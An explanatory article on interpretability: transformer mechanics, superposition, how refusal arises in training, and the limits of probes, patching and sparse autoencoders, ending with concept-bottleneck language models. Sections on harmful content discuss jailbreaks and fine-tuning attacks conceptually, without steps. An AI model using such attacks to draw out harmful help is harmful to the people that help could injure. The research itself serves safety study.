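# Language models built to be interpretable, and the internal mechanisms of harmful content

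## What happens inside a language model when it answers or refuses?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how likely each possible next word fragment is, picks one, and repeats. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that an automatic training procedure has adjusted, and no engineer wrote the rules those numbers implement. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover those rules.

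Researchers in that field have mostly studied two questions separately. The first is whether a model can be built so that people can read its computation directly, instead of explaining it after the fact. The second is which internal parts of ordinary models produce harmful text, such as abuse or usable instructions for a crime, and which parts make them decline. Answering the first ought to help with the second, since a harmful mechanism should be easier to find in a model that people can read. Work on both starts with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

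### From a prompt to the next word

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model continued with "Austin".

A tokenizer first splits this prompt into about ten tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks. The model then looks up each token's row in a large table called the embedding matrix. Each row is a vector, or list of numbers. In Gaperon, the Llama-style model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

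That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it. The contents of the stream at one position after one layer are a hidden state. Each layer makes two additions to it. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and leaving out a rescaling step, position $i$ at layer $l$ changes as follows:

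$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The first addition comes from attention heads, which move information between positions. A head compares the current position with itself and every earlier one, turns the comparisons into proportions $a_{ij}$ that sum to one, and adds the mixture $\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O$ to the stream, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are fixed matrices. The last word of the prompt, "is", carries no information about Texas, so heads have to bring in the relevant information from "Dallas" and "capital". Because a position receives nothing from later ones, only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and the model takes its prediction from there.

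The second addition comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a set of neurons that works on one position at a time. Neuron $u$ takes the dot product of the hidden state $x$ and its input weights, then applies a simple non-linear function $g$ to get its activation $n_u = g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)$. It then adds $n_u$ times its output weights to the stream. One can think of the input weights as a pattern the neuron detects and the output weights as what it adds when the pattern is present.

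After the last layer, a linear layer called the unembedding turns the hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, the logit of "Austin" is also a sum, with a separate term for each head, each MLP layer and the original embedding. Researchers can therefore examine how much one part of the model contributed to one word.

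A model's weights are the entries of its matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every prompt. Its activations are the values it computes from a particular text, such as hidden states, neuron outputs and logits. The proportions $a_{ij}$ are also activations, although the literature calls them "attention weights". Changing the activations affects a single run, while changing the weights alters the model for every text it processes afterwards.

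Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal signals for Dallas that raised signals for Texas, which combined with signals for "capital" to favour "Austin". The model also used a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas signals and switched on California signals taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used the state as an intermediate step. They could not identify this step from the neurons directly, so they had to train a second network, with 30 million replacement units, to stand in for the MLP layers. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

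A chain like this is a circuit, a small set of connected model parts that together carry out one task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, define a circuit's nodes as single neurons and single channels of the attention heads and the residual stream, and its edges as nonzero weights between nodes. In a model they trained specially for this research, 12 nodes and 9 edges are enough to close a quotation in Python code. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the mark and the second to copy its type.

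### Why neurons are hard to read

Neurons in an ordinary model rarely have a role that is easy to name like that. Most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) was the first clear demonstration that neural networks do this.

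Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts: French text, medical text and insults. For simplicity, a neuron's value can be negative as well as positive. Each concept gets a direction, with 120° between any two, so French text is (1, 0), medical text is (−0.5, 0.87) and insults are (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads a concept back by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in that concept's direction, adding the two products and replacing a negative result with zero.

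| Concepts in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Read back: French, medical, insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Medical | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Insults | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| French and medical | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to show both the benefit and the drawback. The network recovers a concept perfectly when it is the only one present, because the overlap between any two directions is −0.5 and the last step removes it. When two concepts are present, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are present, the neurons have the same values as they do for a text with none.

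Neuron 1 alone cannot identify insults, because it changes for all three concepts and a value of −0.5 fits both insults and medical text. Switching off neuron 2 makes insults and medical text identical rather than removing the insults.

The packing is worthwhile only when concepts are sparse, meaning absent from most texts. If each of the three concepts appears independently in one text in a hundred, two or more appear together in about three texts in ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity in small trained networks with five concepts and two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Larger spaces have far more room because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with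 the number of dimensions.

The residual stream also has too few dimensions to give each neuron that writes to it a separate one. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1.

A neuron can respond to several concepts even without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two concepts can have perpendicular directions that lie at 45° to the neurons. Every neuron then responds to both concepts, but a rotation separates them. Elhage and colleagues also wrote that it was very unclear how far their results from toy models apply to real networks. With or without superposition, the natural unit of meaning is usually a direction across many neurons. Researchers can look for such directions after training and check them by probing, ablation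 or steering, or they can try to train a model that does not mix its concepts.

### Where in training refusal comes from

The weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them in stages. Olmo 3 is a useful example because its developers published the data and intermediate models for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which gradually adjusts the weights to make the next token of the training text more probable. Training continues on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and then on long documents. This produces a base model, which continues text but has had little training as an assistant.

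Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the texts are now requests with example answers, a small share of which are refusals. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's recipe has 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, of which 10,957 come from CoCoNot, one of its safety datasets.

Preference optimisation then works with pairs of answers to the same request. For safety training, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes sampling three answers to a harmful prompt and keeping a pair when the model has produced both a refusal and an unsafe completion. The refusal $y^+$ is the preferred answer and the unsafe completion $y^-$ the rejected one. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

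$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls as the refusal gains probability relative to the unsafe answer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

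Olmo 3 learns to refuse mostly during supervised fine-tuning. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version on harmful requests after each training stage. On the SORRY-Bench benchmark, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests, and supervised fine-tuning cut this to 3.0%. The rate rose after DPO and was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after fine-tuning and 9.8% at the end of training. Later stages can therefore undo some of what the model learned in an earlier one, perhaps because most of their data is meant to teach other things.

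The base model gave harmful help in 39% of cases and none in the other 61%. Some of those other responses will be rambling text that helps nobody, but not all of them. The research post *Base LLMs refuse too* found that models develop some capacity to refuse during pretraining, so this capacity does not come entirely from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also discourage refusal. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* concerns models that developers train to comply with every request, however harmful.

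Lindsey and colleagues suggest how fine-tuning changes a model internally. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model will advertise either product alone, but it refuses the combination, which gives off a toxic gas. Across this and 200 other harmful prompts, they found that signals for particular dangers feed into general "harmful request" signals. The specific signals are active mostly on ordinary web-style text, while the general ones are active mostly when a user in a dialogue asks for something harmful. The general signals drive refusal, which in this model usually begins with the word "I". When the researchers built their dictionary of signals from pretraining text alone, it contained hardly any for refusal. They hypothesize that pretraining supplies knowledge of many separate harms and fine-tuning connects these to a common response.

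### What counts as harmful, and four abilities

Experiments on "harmful content" measure at least three things, and a result about one may not hold for the others. The oldest work studies toxic language, meaning insults, slurs and threats. In these experiments, the model continues a prompt, and a separate classifier scores how toxic the continuation is.

Compliance with dangerous requests is a different matter, since working malware need not contain a rude word. Latif and colleagues report an unsafe rate. For $n$ requests with $K$ sampled answers each, it is

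$$\hat U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(x_i, y_{ik})$$

where $h$ is 1 if a judge, itself a language model, finds substantive help towards the harmful request $x_i$ in the answer $y_{ik}$, and 0 otherwise. The details matter. One small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, produced a recorded final answer to only 63.8% of AILuminate requests. Of the answers it did give, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting the missing ones as safe would lower the figure to 11.7% without the model having refused anything more. Other studies use a graded score. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, rely on StrongREJECT, a classifier that rates answers from 0 to 1 for both willingness and specific, relevant detail, so an answer that agrees to help and then offers nothing usable scores low.

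The third measure is broad misalignment. Researchers fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as wrong medical advice, and then ask it open-ended questions about other things. A judge rates the replies for alignment and coherence. Orgad and colleagues count a misaligned reply only if it falls outside the topic of the fine-tuning, because a model trained to give bad medical advice is expected to give it.

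A model also has four abilities related to harm, which people often don't distinguish when they call a model "safe". Asked for malware, a model might write the program, recognise that the request is harmful, explain what damage the program would do, or refuse. Orgad and colleagues measure each ability separately: production by the StrongREJECT score, recognition by accuracy on matched harmful and harmless examples, explanation by a judge model's assessment, and refusal by searching for characteristic phrases. A content moderator would want a model that can recognise and explain harmful content but not produce it. Whether that is possible depends on whether production shares weights with the other two abilities, which nobody can tell from the outputs of an intact model.

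### The question a jailbreak raises

A jailbreak is any input or change that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks are mainly a security problem, but they also provide evidence about what is inside the model.

A model that refuses to write malware may lack the ability, or it may have the ability along with something that blocks its use. Refusals alone can't distinguish these cases, however many we observe. A successful jailbreak shows that the model has the ability, provided the answer contains working detail that the prompt did not supply. The output depends only on the prompt, the weights and some random sampling, so the weights must already have contained that detail or the means of working it out.

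If an attacker jailbreaks a model by fine-tuning it on harmful answers, its compliance doesn't show that it already had the ability to produce them, because the new training may have added that ability. Orgad and colleagues therefore separate fine-tuning attacks from attacks that teach the model nothing about harmful compliance. Attacks of the second kind also work on aligned models.

A language model's ability to give harmful answers is in its weights, but it could be stored there in different ways. The weights used for harmful answers might be the same ones used for recipes and cover letters, in which case nobody could remove the ability without badly damaging the rest of the model. Or a small group of weights might matter for harmful answers in particular, and then a researcher could find it, switch it off and see which other abilities remain.

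## What makes a model interpretable by design?

Researchers who want to know whether a model keeps its harmful abilities in a separate place usually have to start with an ordinary model that is already trained. Their tools are post-hoc, meaning they explain the model from outside and played no part in training it. The argument for building interpretable models rests largely on what these tools fail to establish.

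### Reading information out of a model

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states. To learn whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, the researcher collects hidden states for both kinds, trains the probe to tell them apart and tests it on new requests. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the hidden states, but the model may not use it.

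In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every main verb in the training data was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. Accuracy fell to 61.4% when the networks started with random vectors instead.

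Probes can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that appeared to respond, because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper describes probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative, using the hidden states of BERT, an older language model, and of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes did better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but on no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. Probes can work on a random network because its hidden states still depend on the words in the review. Probes for parts of speech did better on the middle layers of the trained model than on the random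 copies.

Input attribution gives each token in the prompt a score for its effect on the output. The most direct method removes token $i$ and measures the change in the logit $\ell_y$ of the output token $y$:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

A method that takes less compute uses the gradient, which is how fast the logit changes when the token's vector changes very slightly. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report from the developer Guide Labs, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object to both this method and word removal as people normally use them. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while people usually want to know what would happen without the word. Removing the word means putting something in its place, such as a vector of zeros. If training never included such a replacement, the output may change because of the replacement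 rather than because the word is missing.

### Changing a model while it runs

Activation patching, ablation and steering all alter activations and measure the effect on the output, so they can provide evidence that the model uses those activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains patching with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves the model's activations on the first prompt, then runs the model on the second and overwrites one activation with its saved value. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched part of the model carries information about the landmark. Parts that deal with English grammar do the same thing for both prompts, so this comparison can't find them.

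Suppose a model refuses one prompt and complies with a similar one. Copying an activation from the refusing run into the complying run tests whether that part of the model is sufficient to restore refusal. Copying in the reverse direction tests whether it is necessary for refusal. These tests can give opposite results. If refusal requires parts A and B together, disrupting either one stops it, but restoring only one does nothing. If either part is enough by itself, restoring one brings refusal back, but disrupting one has no effect because the other still works. A researcher therefore needs both tests to detect the parts in both cases.

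Real models contain such redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over a task when a researcher switches off the attention head that normally does it. In one measurement, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head looked much less important than it was.

Ablation tests whether a part of the model is necessary, and it needs no second prompt. The researcher sets the part to zero, or to its average over many texts, and checks what breaks. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that both zero and average values can take a model far from any state it would normally be in. Some of the damage may then come from the unusual value. Because of superposition, ablating one neuron can also disturb several concepts.

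Steering usually means adding a direction to the hidden state. If adding a direction makes the model refuse requests for recipes, that direction is sufficient to cause refusal. But without steering, the model may refuse through a different mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which an intervention on a few directions had the expected effect only by activating an alternative pathway. If removing the direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, that would be evidence that the direction is also necessary for refusal.

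### Sparse autoencoders

With all of these tools, the researcher has to choose what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a list of candidates without labels. It is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_j$ from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

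The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises large or numerous feature activations $z_j$. After training, a person, or more often another language model, reads the texts that activate each feature and names the feature. The loss has no term for meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two concepts that always occur together in the data.

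The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in those weights. Two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, each with a dictionary of 131,000 features, shared only 30% of their features. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a single autoencoder probably misses many meaningful ones. An older type of autoencoder learned more consistent features across starting weights.

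Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each captured 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. Almost all the directions those three recovered were common ones, so autoencoders may also miss features for harmful content, which is rare in most text.

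The researchers used a real model, Gemma-2-2B, to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. A language model predicted from each feature's description which texts would activate it, and its predictions scored 0.88 for the restricted version and 0.90 for the ordinary one. In a test of targeted edits, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken in Paris, the restricted version scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72.

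These results are less damning than "no better than random" suggests. The restricted directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which is a lot in a space where two random directions are almost perpendicular. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6. They present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

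### When several explanations fit

Even a perfect test of each part might support more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit could be consistently read as a set of logic gates in 536 ways, which makes about 45,500 explanations for one very simple behaviour. Many of these explanations are similar, because circuits that differ by a single connection count separately, but they also include different algorithms.

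This problem might be more or less severe in larger models. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number fell, at least up to four gates. Language models are very wide, but they also learn many tasks. For circuits in general, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the evidence does not hold up when seven defensible choices in the analysis are changed.

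People who use post-hoc tools can reply that an explanation is useful if it predicts a model's behaviour and lets people control it, whether or not it is the only one. Méloux and colleagues also set out this pragmatic view, and Paulo and Belrose recommend applying it to autoencoder features, treating a dictionary as one convenient way of dividing up the activations when another may serve equally well. This seems right for steering a model. It is less helpful for showing that a model has no other route to a harmful answer, because that requires ruling out the alternatives.

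Another reply is that better controls can fix much of the trouble. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends also running every analysis on randomised versions of the model, and notes that 20 of them are enough for a conventional significance test. The parts-of-speech result shows that a finding can pass this test. The paper recommends the same comparison for interpretable models, even if they look readable.

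### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) makes the best-known case for giving up on post-hoc explanation. Rudin criticizes explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, while one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong about the original in the other 10% of cases, and users can't tell which ones.

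A model that imitates another can also match its outputs while using different inputs. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model could predict the scores well while describing a calculation that COMPAS doesn't perform.

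Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read in full. The CORELS algorithm learned one from data on Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Otherwise it predicts none. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

Some parts of this argument apply to language models better than others. Patching and ablation act on the original model, so they avoid the problem of imitation, but they still face the problems of redundancy and strange values. Sparse autoencoders are closer to what Rudin criticises. Her evidence that readable models need not be less accurate comes mainly from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age. A language model receives tokens instead, and nobody has a short list of rules for writing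 an essay. Her proposal to restrict the form of the model itself still applies, but researchers have to measure what the model loses as a result. Rudin also holds that no single definition of interpretability can fit every field, so one for language models has to come from people who work on them.

### A criterion and five families

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, an April 2026 survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues, defines a model as intrinsically interpretable, or interpretable by design, if its readable parts are part of the computation that produces its output, so that changing them directly changes the output. A probe doesn't meet this criterion because the model produces the same text without it. The survey sorts designs into five families by their main mechanism, though some designs fit more than one.

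| Family | What the designers build in | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Operations with a clear mathematical meaning | A sum of learned curves, one per input | Limits what the model can express |
| Concept alignment | Internal variables that match concepts people can name | Concept bottleneck | Needs labels and can lose other information |
| Representational decomposability | Separate vectors or subspaces for separate factors | Backpack model, which adds up several "sense" vectors for each word | Meanings may not simply add |
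| Explicit modularisation | Separate modules and a router that chooses among them | Mixture of experts | The router may overuse some modules |
| Latent sparsity induction | Few active connections or neurons | Weight-sparse transformer | Inefficient on current hardware |

Every weight of an ordinary transformer also lies on the path of computation, and changing it can change the output. The criterion therefore relies on the word "readable" to exclude ordinary models, but doesn't define it. Gao, Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no accepted definition or measure, and that a sparse part can still mix several meanings.

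### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues try to make the missing part explicit. Their definition, which guided the design of their own model, Steerling-8B, applies to a particular kind of explanation rather than to every neuron. For concepts, the explanation divides the logit of an output token $y$ into a contribution $\phi_c(y)$ from each concept $c$ and an unexplained remainder $\rho(y)$:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

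The first condition, nativeness, requires the variables in the explanation to be part of the computation that produces the output. This is close to the survey's criterion.

The second condition, agreement, requires the explanation to predict what an intervention will do before anyone tries it. If $\hat\Delta\ell_y$ is the predicted change in the logit and $\Delta\ell_y$ the observed one, then for a chosen tolerance $\xi$

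$$|\Delta\ell_y - \hat\Delta\ell_y| \le \xi$$

Suppose the logit of "penalty" is 2.8, made up of 2.0 from a football concept, 0.5 from a law concept and a remainder of 0.3. By this explanation, switching off the football concept should lower the logit by 2.0. If the logit falls by 1.9, the explanation's error is 0.1. When the concepts feed straight into a linear output layer, the error is always zero because the logit is the sum of the concepts' contributions and the remainder.

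An intervention is valid if training prepared the model for it. A model trained on many inputs containing a special "blank" token can respond sensibly when a researcher blanks out a word. Edits to concepts must stay within the range of values that occur in practice.

These three conditions make an explanation causally faithful, but they would still hold if someone shuffled the names of the concepts. The fourth condition, interpretation, therefore requires each name to describe accurately what its variable encodes. Madsen and colleagues give an example of concept leakage, in which a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The explanation would correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but a reader would misunderstand why the output changed.

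The last condition is coverage. The named variables must account for at least a chosen share $\zeta$ of the prediction, and the developers must report the remainder. Without this condition, a model could count as interpretable because it has a few accurate concepts, even if they hardly affect what it writes.

Madsen and colleagues argue that probes, sparse autoencoders and gradients fail on agreement, and that removing words usually fails on validity. They mean that ordinary training guarantees neither property, though they accept that each tool can succeed in a given case. Their definition is also a matter of degree, because it depends on the choice of $\xi$ and $\zeta$. With a generous tolerance and a low threshold, almost anything would qualify.

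### Three test cases

A linear model might rate toxicity as twice the number of insults in a text plus three times the number of threats. Each additional insult raises the score by exactly two, and the two counts account for the whole score. The model meets all five conditions, provided that the counts are accurate and the training texts included similar combinations. A linear formula applied to the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state still meets the conditions of nativeness and exact agreement, but nobody can say what the numbers mean. A linear model is readable only if its inputs are, and Rudin adds that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

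Any neuron or head in an ordinary transformer meets the condition of nativeness, but agreement is harder to meet. Suppose an attention head contributes 2.0 to a logit, and a researcher predicts that switching it off will lower the logit by 2.0. If backup heads restore 70% of that, the logit falls by only 0.6, and the researcher's prediction is off by 1.4. Most neurons also fail on interpretation because they respond to several unrelated things, so the parts that people can name cover little of any of the model's predictions.

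Adding a sparse autoencoder doesn't change this while it remains a separate network. The boundary between post-hoc and built-in interpretability blurs if a researcher inserts the autoencoder into the model, so that the model continues from the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$. The features are then part of the model's computation, as the survey requires. But the result is a slightly different model, and the features have names that somebody chose after training and that may not be accurate.

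The third case is a model with named concepts and an opaque side channel, an extra route for information that the concepts miss. CB-LLM, a language model with a concept bottleneck, is of this kind. The survey counts such hybrids as interpretable by design and accepts that they give up some fidelity in return for performance. Under the five conditions, the answer depends on coverage, and even high coverage can mislead. Suppose a model is about to begin its answer to a harmful request with either "Sorry" or "Sure":

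| First word | From named concepts | From side channel | Logit | Share from concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 6.1 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 97% |
| Sure | 6.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 80% |

The concepts supply most of both logits and favour refusal by 0.1. The model will probably comply anyway, because the side channel adds 1.3 more to "Sure" than to "Sorry". Contributions to the difference between the two logits therefore show what decides between refusal and compliance, while contributions to each logit's total can be misleading.

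## Can a model be made to predict through named concepts?

Predicting from named concepts alone works well for sorting texts into categories but not for writing them. The earliest models of this type worked this way, without a side channel like the one that turned "Sorry" into "Sure". Such a channel looks like an obvious flaw in a model that people are supposed to be able to read.

### The concept bottleneck

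Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020, for classification. In the notation of Madsen and colleagues, a function $\phi$ turns the input $x$ into a list of concept activations $c$, and a second function $\psi$ predicts the answer $y$ from that list:

$$x \xrightarrow{\phi} c \xrightarrow{\psi} y$$

Training uses one loss that compares the concept activations with concept labels and another that compares the prediction with the right answer. If $\psi$ is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of the concept activations, so anyone can correct a wrong activation and work out the new prediction.

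In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to text. Their system, CB-LLM, has one version that classifies text and another that writes it. For the classifier, they asked ChatGPT for features typical of each class, which gave them 248 concepts for Yelp reviews, including "Overpriced" and "Amazing flavors". A separate model scored how close each review was in meaning to each concept, and they used these scores instead of human labels. With the concept layer on top of RoBERTa, a small, older language model, CB-LLM correctly classified 98.1% of reviews as positive or negative, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa.

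When the researchers switched off the concept "Overpriced", the predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. By another model's classification, 2,162 of these reviews (79%) clearly described something as overpriced, so the concept mostly affected the reviews it should have.

CB-LLM's high accuracy depends on a correction to the concept scores. Without it, the model classified 93.1% of the Yelp reviews correctly. The correction sets a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belongs to a different class from the review, so a negative review that praises the food gets a zero for "Amazing flavors". The concept labels therefore contain some information about the review's class, and the neuron for "Amazing flavors" probably learns something closer to "amazing flavors, in a review that is positive overall".

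A few hundred concepts can be enough to choose between two classes, but a language model has to choose among roughly 100,000 tokens at every step, and the right choice may depend on an open bracket or a surname three paragraphs earlier. Gao and colleagues point out in their survey that a strict bottleneck may discard information the task needs if nobody listed a concept for it. If "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Spain is" both fully activate only a concept for European capitals, the model has to predict the same next word for both.

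### Adding a side channel

The version of CB-LLM that writes text therefore has two parallel layers on top of Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. One layer has a neuron for each named concept. The other is an unsupervised layer whose neurons have no labels and can represent any other information. A final linear layer computes the logits from both.

This creates a new problem, because the final layer can take everything it needs from the unlabelled neurons. The concept neurons would then still detect their concepts accurately, but they would have little effect on the text. Sun and colleagues try to prevent this by removing concept information from the unsupervised layer. During training, a linear classifier tries to identify the concept from that layer's output. Training improves the classifier's guesses and, at the same time, adjusts the unsupervised layer until the classifier gives every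 concept the same probability. This is adversarial training, and the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_t + \mathcal{L}_d + \mathcal{L}_e + \lambda R(W)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ penalises wrong concept activations, $\mathcal{L}_t$ wrong next tokens and $\mathcal{L}_d$ wrong guesses by the classifier. The term $\mathcal{L}_e = \sum_k p_k \log p_k$ is lowest when the classifier's probabilities $p_k$ are all equal. $R(W)$ penalises large weights between the concept neurons and the vocabulary. The researchers discard the classifier after training.

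The researchers tested the model on four datasets, using each dataset's classes as the concepts. To measure steerability, they set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class. They also measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable the generated text is to another language model. Lower values usually mean more fluent text.

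| Dataset | Concepts | Steerability without adversarial training | Steerability with it | Perplexity without it | Perplexity with it | Perplexity of ordinary fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 59.2 | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| AGnews | 4 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 17.9 | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 35.1 | 37.6 | 41.5 |

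Adversarial training raised steerability on every dataset, most on DBpedia. Sun and colleagues describe the results without it as close to random. That description fits SST2, but a random choice among DBpedia's 14 classes would succeed only about 7% of the time, so the concept neurons still had some influence on that dataset.

Perhaps the most useful result is that adversarial training hardly changed how accurately the concept neurons identified the concept in a text. Accuracy with and without it differed by at most 0.4 percentage points on all four datasets. A neuron can therefore detect its concept very well in a model that makes little use of it. Probes have the same weakness, but here it appears inside a model built to be interpretable.

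The model with the concept layer wrote less fluent text than the ordinary model on three of the four datasets, and on Yelp the perplexity nearly doubled. With Llama 2 13B instead of Llama 3 8B, its text was less fluent on all four. The researchers consider the differences small because perplexity can reach about 500 for sentences that aren't fluent. The sentences are probably grammatical, but the results don't show that the concept layer leaves fluency intact.

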